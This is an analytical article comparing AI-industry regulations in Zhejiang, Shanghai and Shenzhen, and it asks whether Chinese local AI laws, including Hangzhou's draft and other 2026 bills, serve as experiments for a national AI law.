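Articles 13 to 18 of Shanghai's regulations cover the resources that AI developers need. The economy and informatization department must write procedures for supplying public computing power, offer extra computing as a reward, and ensure that smaller companies can afford access. The city also plans data centres with its neighbours, supports open-source projects and surveys the data that important companies and industries hold. Under Article 18, it keeps an updated list of open public data, specifically including health and self-driving data, and must give small companies and individual developers fair use of the listed data. The city encourages companies to sell data products through the Shanghai Data Exchange.

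Shenzhen's regulation covers similar topics in Articles 26 to 36 but relies more on encouragement. It encourages universities and companies to open up computing resources, using the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain platform. The city must build a public data platform and promote testing and certification services. Article 33 also requires companies and researchers to remove identifying details from lawfully obtained personal data before giving it to others, unless laws or regulations provide otherwise.

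Zhejiang's laws offer AI companies less computing support, but the province has had rules on opening public data since 2020. In 2026, Shenzhen's government still had to write new rules on the subject.

The three places compare as follows. The Zhejiang article numbers refer to its digital-economy regulations.

| | Zhejiang's provincial laws | Shanghai | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Digital economy; public data | AI industry | AI industry |
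| Definition of AI | None | Theories, methods, technologies and systems that simulate and extend human intelligence (Art. 2) | Simulating, extending or expanding human intelligence by computer (Art. 2) |
| Treatment of risk | Inclusive and prudent supervision in general (Art. 43); no AI grades | List and compliance review for high risk; disclosure and later control for the rest (Art. 65) | Prior assessment for high risk; disclosure and tracking for the rest (Art. 66); trials before standards (Art. 44) |
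| Duties on companies | Lawful data handling (Arts. 19, 22); platform rules and complaints (Art. 44) | Banned conduct (Art. 67); biometrics (Art. 68); fair use in employment (Art. 69) | Ethics training (Art. 69); explaining some algorithms (Art. 71); risk assessment and banned conduct (Art. 72) |
| Penalties | One fine, for builders (Art. 60); otherwise higher law (Art. 59) | None of its own | None of its own; national law applies (Art. 72) |
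| Ethics body | None for AI | Expert committee, mostly advisory (Art. 66) | City committee that also supervises companies (Art. 65) |
| Data and computing | Public bodies share and open data (Art. 20); companies can get licences for some of the rest | Public computing for smaller companies (Art. 13); updated list of open data (Art. 18) | Public data platform (Art. 31); encouragement to share computing (Art. 34) |

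### Who is forgiven, and for what

All three places promise some tolerance of new technology, but to different people. Zhejiang's Article 58 mainly protects officials who acted properly but whose pilot project failed, while a company whose product fails gets no similar protection from regulators.

Shanghai's Article 65 lets departments list minor violations in AI development for which they will give companies criticism and guidance instead of punishment. The national penalty law already lets officials leave some violations unpunished, so the article adds less than it seems to. According to *上海市再推出4份企业轻微违法免罚清单* (2021), from the city's justice bureau (上海市司法局), front-line officers often didn't know how to use that discretion or didn't dare to. The city therefore began listing specific cases, starting with fields such as market regulation and water.

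A draft city guideline called for every city department with penalty powers to produce a list of unpunished minor violations by the end of 2022, so AI companies would probably have benefited from such lists even without Article 65. The economy and informatization commission's list has applied since May 2023. The commission named the penalty law and the citywide guideline as its basis, and the first item is unlicensed use of radio frequencies. Under the draft guideline, each department lists violations in its own field, so the cyberspace authorities would have to decide whether to excuse a late algorithm filing.

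Shenzhen's Article 44 helps a company that has done nothing wrong but has no Chinese standard to meet. Of the three provisions, it could be the most useful to a start-up, because it can bring a product into real use earlier. It is also the only one that obliges officials to let a company do something, though the uncertainty about risk grades weakens it.

### One chatbot in three cities

Suppose a company in Hangzhou offers the public a chatbot that answers general questions, writes text and remembers earlier conversations. National rules require the company to use lawful training data, filter prohibited content, verify users' identities and label the output. Because the chatbot can influence public opinion, it also needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. If the company designs it as a companion, the 2026 rules on human-like services also apply.

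Zhejiang's digital-economy regulations add almost nothing to this. If the service counts as an internet platform, the company needs platform rules, a credit system for accounts and a complaints procedure. It may also get into the province's purchasing catalogue. According to 瞭望, a draft Hangzhou regulation would also require providers to assess an algorithm's fairness and explain its principles and limits to users.

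A company that moves to Shanghai has the same national duties but deals with different officials. By 30 June 2026 Shanghai had registered 196 generative AI services, according to 新华每日电讯's *九年之约，上海“日新日异”迈向“AI之城”* (2026). A centre in one of the city's AI parks advises companies on data security and algorithm filing, 看看新闻Knews reported. Local officials also enforce the national rules. Under a national campaign, the city's internet regulator had app stores remove 54 noncompliant apps and penalised three service sites that refused to change their practices, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025).

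The Shanghai regulations change less for the company. It could apply for public computing power, which may matter more to it than any of the governance articles. It must avoid the conduct on the city's banned list, and Article 68 applies if it provides face or voice recognition. The city encourages it to submit an evaluation report if the model involves the public interest, but the company may decline. If another business uses the chatbot to screen job applicants, Article 69 puts the duty not to discriminate on that business.

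If the company moved to Shenzhen, it would also have to assess the chatbot's risks, review it against ethical norms and train its staff in ethics. The national ethics measures of 2026 may require some of the same work, so the extra burden is probably smaller than it was in 2022. Article 71 may also require the company to explain the algorithm publicly if a hospital or government office uses the chatbot to make decisions about people. It is doubtful that this duty applies to a general chatbot that answers homework questions.

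Article 44 is unlikely to help, because national standards already cover generative AI safety and content labels, and a service that can shape public opinion will find it hard to avoid affecting "the public interest". A Shenzhen trial also would not replace the security assessment or filing required by national rules. If the company launched without them, it would face the same national penalties as in Hangzhou or Shanghai. If it filed properly but neglected Shenzhen's ethics training, the ethics committee could criticise it, but the regulations provide no fine.

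## Do local laws serve as experiments for national AI law?

Local laws have served as experiments for national AI law only to a limited extent so far. Local legislatures copy one another's AI clauses, and some scholars expect these clauses to influence the national law. But central authorities acted before the cities did on graded supervision, algorithm explanation and sandboxes. There is also little evidence of how the local clauses worked in practice.

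### Who makes the claim

The official explanation of Shenzhen's 2022 AI regulations, in CSET's translation, presents them as a way to gain legislative experience for the country in emerging fields. It cites an October 2020 plan in which the central Party and government offices required Shenzhen to take the lead in exploring AI, self-driving vehicles, big data and several other fields. The city was therefore acting partly on instructions from Beijing.

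Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the weekly 瞭望 in October 2026 that local legislatures were scouting the way (探路) for national law. Wen Yuheng, of the same institute, argued that when places write similar rules for the same risk, they have reached a consensus that national lawmakers can use. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that court cases, local laws and trial legislation could serve as samples for a unified national law.

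*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the regulation of self-driving and financial AI as moving from local experiments to national standards. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, instead traces the national rules through real-world problems, Party ideology, debate among scholars and companies, and the bureaucracy. His account has no separate stage for local legislation.

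### What a policy experiment involves

Policy experimentation is the practice of trying a policy in some places before the central government decides whether to adopt it nationally. The best-known account is by the German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann. His *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008) describes local officials trying something new with the backing of senior leaders. The central government then spreads the results it likes, sometimes by writing them into national law. The experiments may be trial rules, pilot projects or special zones where officials have wide discretion.

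Shenzhen's regulations fit the first half of this account because the central government told the city to explore. The second half requires someone in Beijing to examine the results and choose among them.

Even then, the lessons may be misleading. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Shaoda Wang and David Yang used government documents to identify more than 600 policy experiments that central ministries had begun since 1980. In over 80 per cent of them, the trial sites were more economically developed than other places. Local politicians seeking promotion also put extra resources into making the trials succeed, which the rest of the country could not match when the policies went nationwide. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results.

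The places now writing AI laws are also mostly rich and coastal. A rule that relies on expert ethics reviewers or subsidised computing might work in Shenzhen but fail in a poor inland city. Wang and Yang studied trials that ministries had launched, while many of the AI bills are local initiatives, so the comparison isn't exact. But places that volunteer may be even less typical than places a ministry picks, because a province with few AI companies has little reason to write an AI law.

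### Whether the local clauses came first

A local law that succeeds as an experiment should come before the national rule, and other places or the central government should adopt it after someone has checked how it worked.

Graded supervision does poorly on the first two counts. Article 23 of the national algorithm provisions, which took effect six months before Shenzhen passed its AI regulations, required regulators to grade services by factors such as their influence on public opinion, number of users and the importance of their data. Shenzhen's general clause on inclusive and prudent supervision, Article 10, closely follows the State Council's 2019 regulations on the business environment.

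瞭望 reports that Shenzhen and Shanghai added stricter treatment of high-risk AI and that the 2026 bills keep it. But the detailed grades are still missing, so the later drafters copied a model that had probably never operated in full.

National law also required explanations of algorithms before Shenzhen did. Since November 2021, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law has let people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them. The algorithm provisions then required providers to publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their recommendation services. Shenzhen's later rule is broader in some ways, but requires only general explanations.

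A 2026 draft from Jiangsu, the province north of Zhejiang, would let people demand an explanation of their own case. It covers algorithmic decisions that may affect personal or public interests in public administration, healthcare, finance, justice and other key fields. The national law requires whoever handles the personal information, such as a bank, to give the explanation. Jiangsu's draft would require it from the AI service provider, so a rejected borrower could arguably ask the company that supplied the bank's scoring system. This approach would be worth testing, though it draws little on Shenzhen's.

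The central bank began supervised trials of financial technology, a form of sandbox, in Beijing in December 2019, almost three years before Shanghai's AI regulations mentioned sandboxes. Zhi wants national AI legislation to provide for sandboxes. Lawmakers drafting such a provision would probably have more evidence from finance than from any AI sandbox under local law.

Zhi also suggests moving algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from ministry rules into higher-level law when the time is right. Those rules are also a kind of experiment in Heilmann's sense, and several have "interim" or "trial" in their titles. They apply across China and regulators already enforce them, so they seem a more likely basis than the two cities' regulations for the core duties in a national law.

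### What Shenzhen's legislature found

Shenzhen's people's congress has checked how the government carries out the city's AI regulations, a procedure called an enforcement inspection (执法检查). Describing the results to 瞭望, an official from the congress's planning and budget committee said AI had brought clear benefits in government services, city management, public welfare and the courts. But the official said there was a tendency to publish lists of tasks for AI without doing enough to put the products to use.

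The congress recommended better support for such applications, and the city government included the advice in later policies for making Shenzhen an AI "pioneer city". This is the clearest example of anyone learning from a local AI law, although it comes from the body that passed the law and concerns support for industry. Findings on risk assessment, the ethics committee or the explanation of algorithms would be more useful for drafting national duties for companies, but the official reported none.

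Article 67 of Shenzhen's regulations could produce further evidence by requiring the science department to run "social experiments" on how AI affects behaviour, income, psychology, employment and fairness. However, these experiments would measure the effects of AI rather than those of the regulations.

Several of the 2026 bills would again require governments to publish lists of tasks. Jiangsu would also evaluate how open places are to AI applications, and Xiamen, in Fujian province, would send advisers to help plan projects on site. Both ideas could help with the problem Shenzhen found, but there is no sign that either legislature took them from the inspection.

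### Hangzhou's draft AI regulations

Hangzhou's development and reform commission drafted the city's regulations on promoting the AI industry, and the public could comment until 27 August 2026. As of mid-October, the city's standing committee had not yet given the draft its first reading.

The most distinctive part is a chapter on open source, which means publishing code or models for others to use and modify, as Hangzhou's DeepSeek does. According to 每日商报's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026), the chapter covers developer communities, the evaluation of open-source talent, a possible foundation, licences and compliance certification. The draft would also grade the security of open-source projects and include a liability exemption for open-source data. Dong Yulan, who heads the commission's AI office, told 瞭望 that open source still lacked clear legal rules and that local governments needed to gain experience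 first. The case for a local experiment is fairly strong here because Hangzhou has companies that could try the rules.

The liability exemption is more doubtful. If a developer published a dataset containing someone's private messages, Hangzhou might be able to tell its officials not to punish an honest mistake, within the limits of national law. But it probably could not stop the person whose messages were published from suing, because only national legislation can set basic civil law.

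A clause on training data has the same weakness. It would use "flexible" supervision to somewhat widen the fair use of copyrighted works in training, while protecting lawful rights. City officials could enforce the rules leniently, but a court would still apply the national Copyright Law. People interviewed by 瞭望 listed both intellectual property in training data and responsibility for harm as subjects for national legislation.

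Hangzhou would also allow limited trials of highly innovative technologies whose risks are uncertain. This goes further than Shenzhen's Article 44, which admits only low-risk products. Dong said the strictness of supervision would depend on the use, the system's level of intelligence and a prior risk assessment, and that the draft left room to add detailed risk lists and standards later. If the city never writes them, Hangzhou will have the same gap as Shenzhen and Shanghai.

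Having to assess whether an algorithm is fair and explainable could add substantial work for providers, depending on how much detail the city requires. Generative AI providers would also need technical measures against illegal content and procedures for content review and emergencies, but national rules already require most of this.

The draft's employment provisions respond to fears that employers will use AI as an excuse to lay off workers. They call for preventing malicious layoffs in AI's name and attempts to avoid labour obligations. They would also have the city's labour department monitor the effects on jobs, and would support retraining and re-employment. But workers would probably still have to rely on national labour law to challenge a dismissal.

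For AI-assisted public decisions, the draft calls for disclosing the algorithm's basic logic and main parameters, and for recording the whole decision process so that others can trace and review the result. If a district used AI to rank subsidy applications, for example, a reviewer could check which factors counted and whether an official had changed the ranking. This looks like the best experiment in the draft because it concerns the government's own conduct and would produce records that could be used to evaluate it.

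Some of the draft's claimed firsts are unconvincing. 每日商报 says the draft is the first to introduce the token (the unit of text or other data that AI models process and companies charge for) and to propose support for one-person companies. But Nanjing's draft, which had its first reading a month earlier, already included both subjects, according to Yangtze Evening Post's *《南京市人工智能产业发展和创新应用促进条例（草案）》进入审议* (2026).

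Hangzhou has also had little time to learn from its own laws. Its robot regulations had been in force for less than three months when the city published the AI draft. A separate bill on making Hangzhou a "city of innovation" partly overlaps with the AI draft. Hangzhou Daily's *一张“网”连算力 一盘“棋”布场景* (2026) reports that the revised version of this bill that the standing committee heard on 27 October includes shared computing power and lists of tasks for new technology.

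### The other bills of 2026

According to Cailian Press's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规在苏州出台* (2026), the Suzhou regulations took effect on 1 December 2026 and are the first AI regulations from a prefecture-level city, the ordinary rank of city below a province. Shenzhen's regulations don't count because Shenzhen has a higher rank. The other bills were still in progress when 瞭望 surveyed them in mid-October.

| Place | Latest known status | Notable provisions |
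|---|---|---|
| Suzhou | In force from 1 December 2026 | Shared data, computing and power; AI in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government |
| Guangzhou | Third reading expected soon in October | Promotion of AI development |
| Jiangsu | First reading on 29 July | Explanation of algorithmic decisions on request; token trading |
| Nanjing | First reading in June | Limited trials of uncertain technologies; monitoring of jobs |
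| Wuxi | At first-reading stage in October | Safety duties for generative AI providers |
| Xiamen | At first-reading stage in October | On-site AI advisers; support for one-person companies |
| Guangdong | Public comments taken; first reading expected soon in October | Rules to promote the production and use of tokens |
| Hangzhou | Public comments taken; first reading expected soon in October | Open source; public decisions; layoffs |

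Jiangsu offers direct evidence that local legislatures borrow ideas from one another. No national law defined the AI industry, so Jiangsu's drafters drew on Shanghai and Shenzhen for a technical definition, according to Xinhua Daily's *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026). National lawmakers could reuse the definition too, but that wouldn't show that local laws serve as experiments, because a definition can be copied without being tested.

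### Copying, slogans and the division of labour

In *央地互动视角下我国数字经济立法之优化*, an article on digital-economy laws, Song Baozhen (2025) supports local experimentation but finds serious faults in how it works. These criticisms also apply to the AI bills, because their drafters use much the same methods.

One fault of these local laws is that they duplicate each other. Between 2020 and 2022, more than 20 provinces and cities passed over 30 regulations on big data or the digital economy, with broadly similar structures and content. Several provinces modelled their regulations on Zhejiang's, and Henan adopted almost the same structure and order of articles. Song accepts that some repetition is natural when a policy spreads. But imitation also helps local drafters avoid conflict with higher law, since officials in Beijing have tended to review local texts strictly.

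This weakens Wen's argument about consensus. Ten similar clauses may mean that ten groups of drafters separately reached the same judgement, or that one group did and the other nine copied it out of caution. If drafters explained what they had borrowed and how it had worked elsewhere, national lawmakers could tell which had happened.

Song also objects that promotion regulations are full of policy slogans. By Song's count, Zhejiang's digital-economy regulations use "advance" 25 times, "promote" 22 times and "encourage" 18 times. Governments can ignore such provisions without breaking the law, or carry out only those they can afford, so the central government learns little from them. Still, a young industry may need support before it needs penalties, and Song agrees that encouragement has its place. Song proposes combining promotion with supervision and turning suitable policies into rules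 that state a condition, the required conduct and a consequence.

The 2026 bills partly serve as experiments for national law. 瞭望 finds more specific and binding safety provisions in them than in 2022, although many of these collect existing national requirements. Repeating national rules on algorithm filing or content labelling may help companies find their duties, but it doesn't test new rules.

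Song's most important objection concerns which level of government should regulate what. Data and online platforms cross provincial borders, and local governments competing for investment may write rules to keep data within their own borders. Song would therefore divide subjects by their reach and importance. The central government would regulate important national matters, such as data ownership, the provinces would regulate less important local ones, and the two levels would share the rest.

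Shenzhen has already run into this limit. The city had to delete rights in personal and public data from a draft of its data regulations because they intruded on basic civil law, so the rights were never tested. Under Song's division, Hangzhou's rules for its own AI-assisted decisions seem suitable for a city, while its clauses on copyright and liability belong in national law.

Song rejects an overly strict reading of these limits, arguing that a local law must avoid conflict with national law but does not need permission for every new idea. Song also argues that some local rules have influenced national ones. The main example is a duty in Shenzhen's data regulations to keep data trading secure and traceable, which Song credits with improving the State Council's later rules on platforms. The similarity between the two sets of rules makes this plausible, but Song cites no drafting records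 to show that the State Council used Shenzhen's text.

### A draft national law from Zhejiang University

Scholars in Zhejiang have also tried to influence national AI law more directly. In October 2026, Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published an expert draft of a national AI law, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026). The draft has no legal force, and the national legislature does not have to consider it.

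The draft addresses questions that a province could hardly settle, such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is responsible for a language model's errors, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence and seek redress. Scholars told Caixin that it also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. Zhejiang's experience with AI companies could help address those complaints.

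Other scholars have been drafting AI laws for years. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a model law in 2023. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, arranged the English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The symposium *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) notes that a second version and a rival scholarly draft had followed by 2024. Zhang Linghan, who now describes local legislatures as scouts, helped write the rival draft.

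None of these texts has yet led to an official bill before the national legislature. An expert draft can propose a more complete system of rights and liability than a local law can, but it provides no evidence of how companies, officials or courts would apply it.
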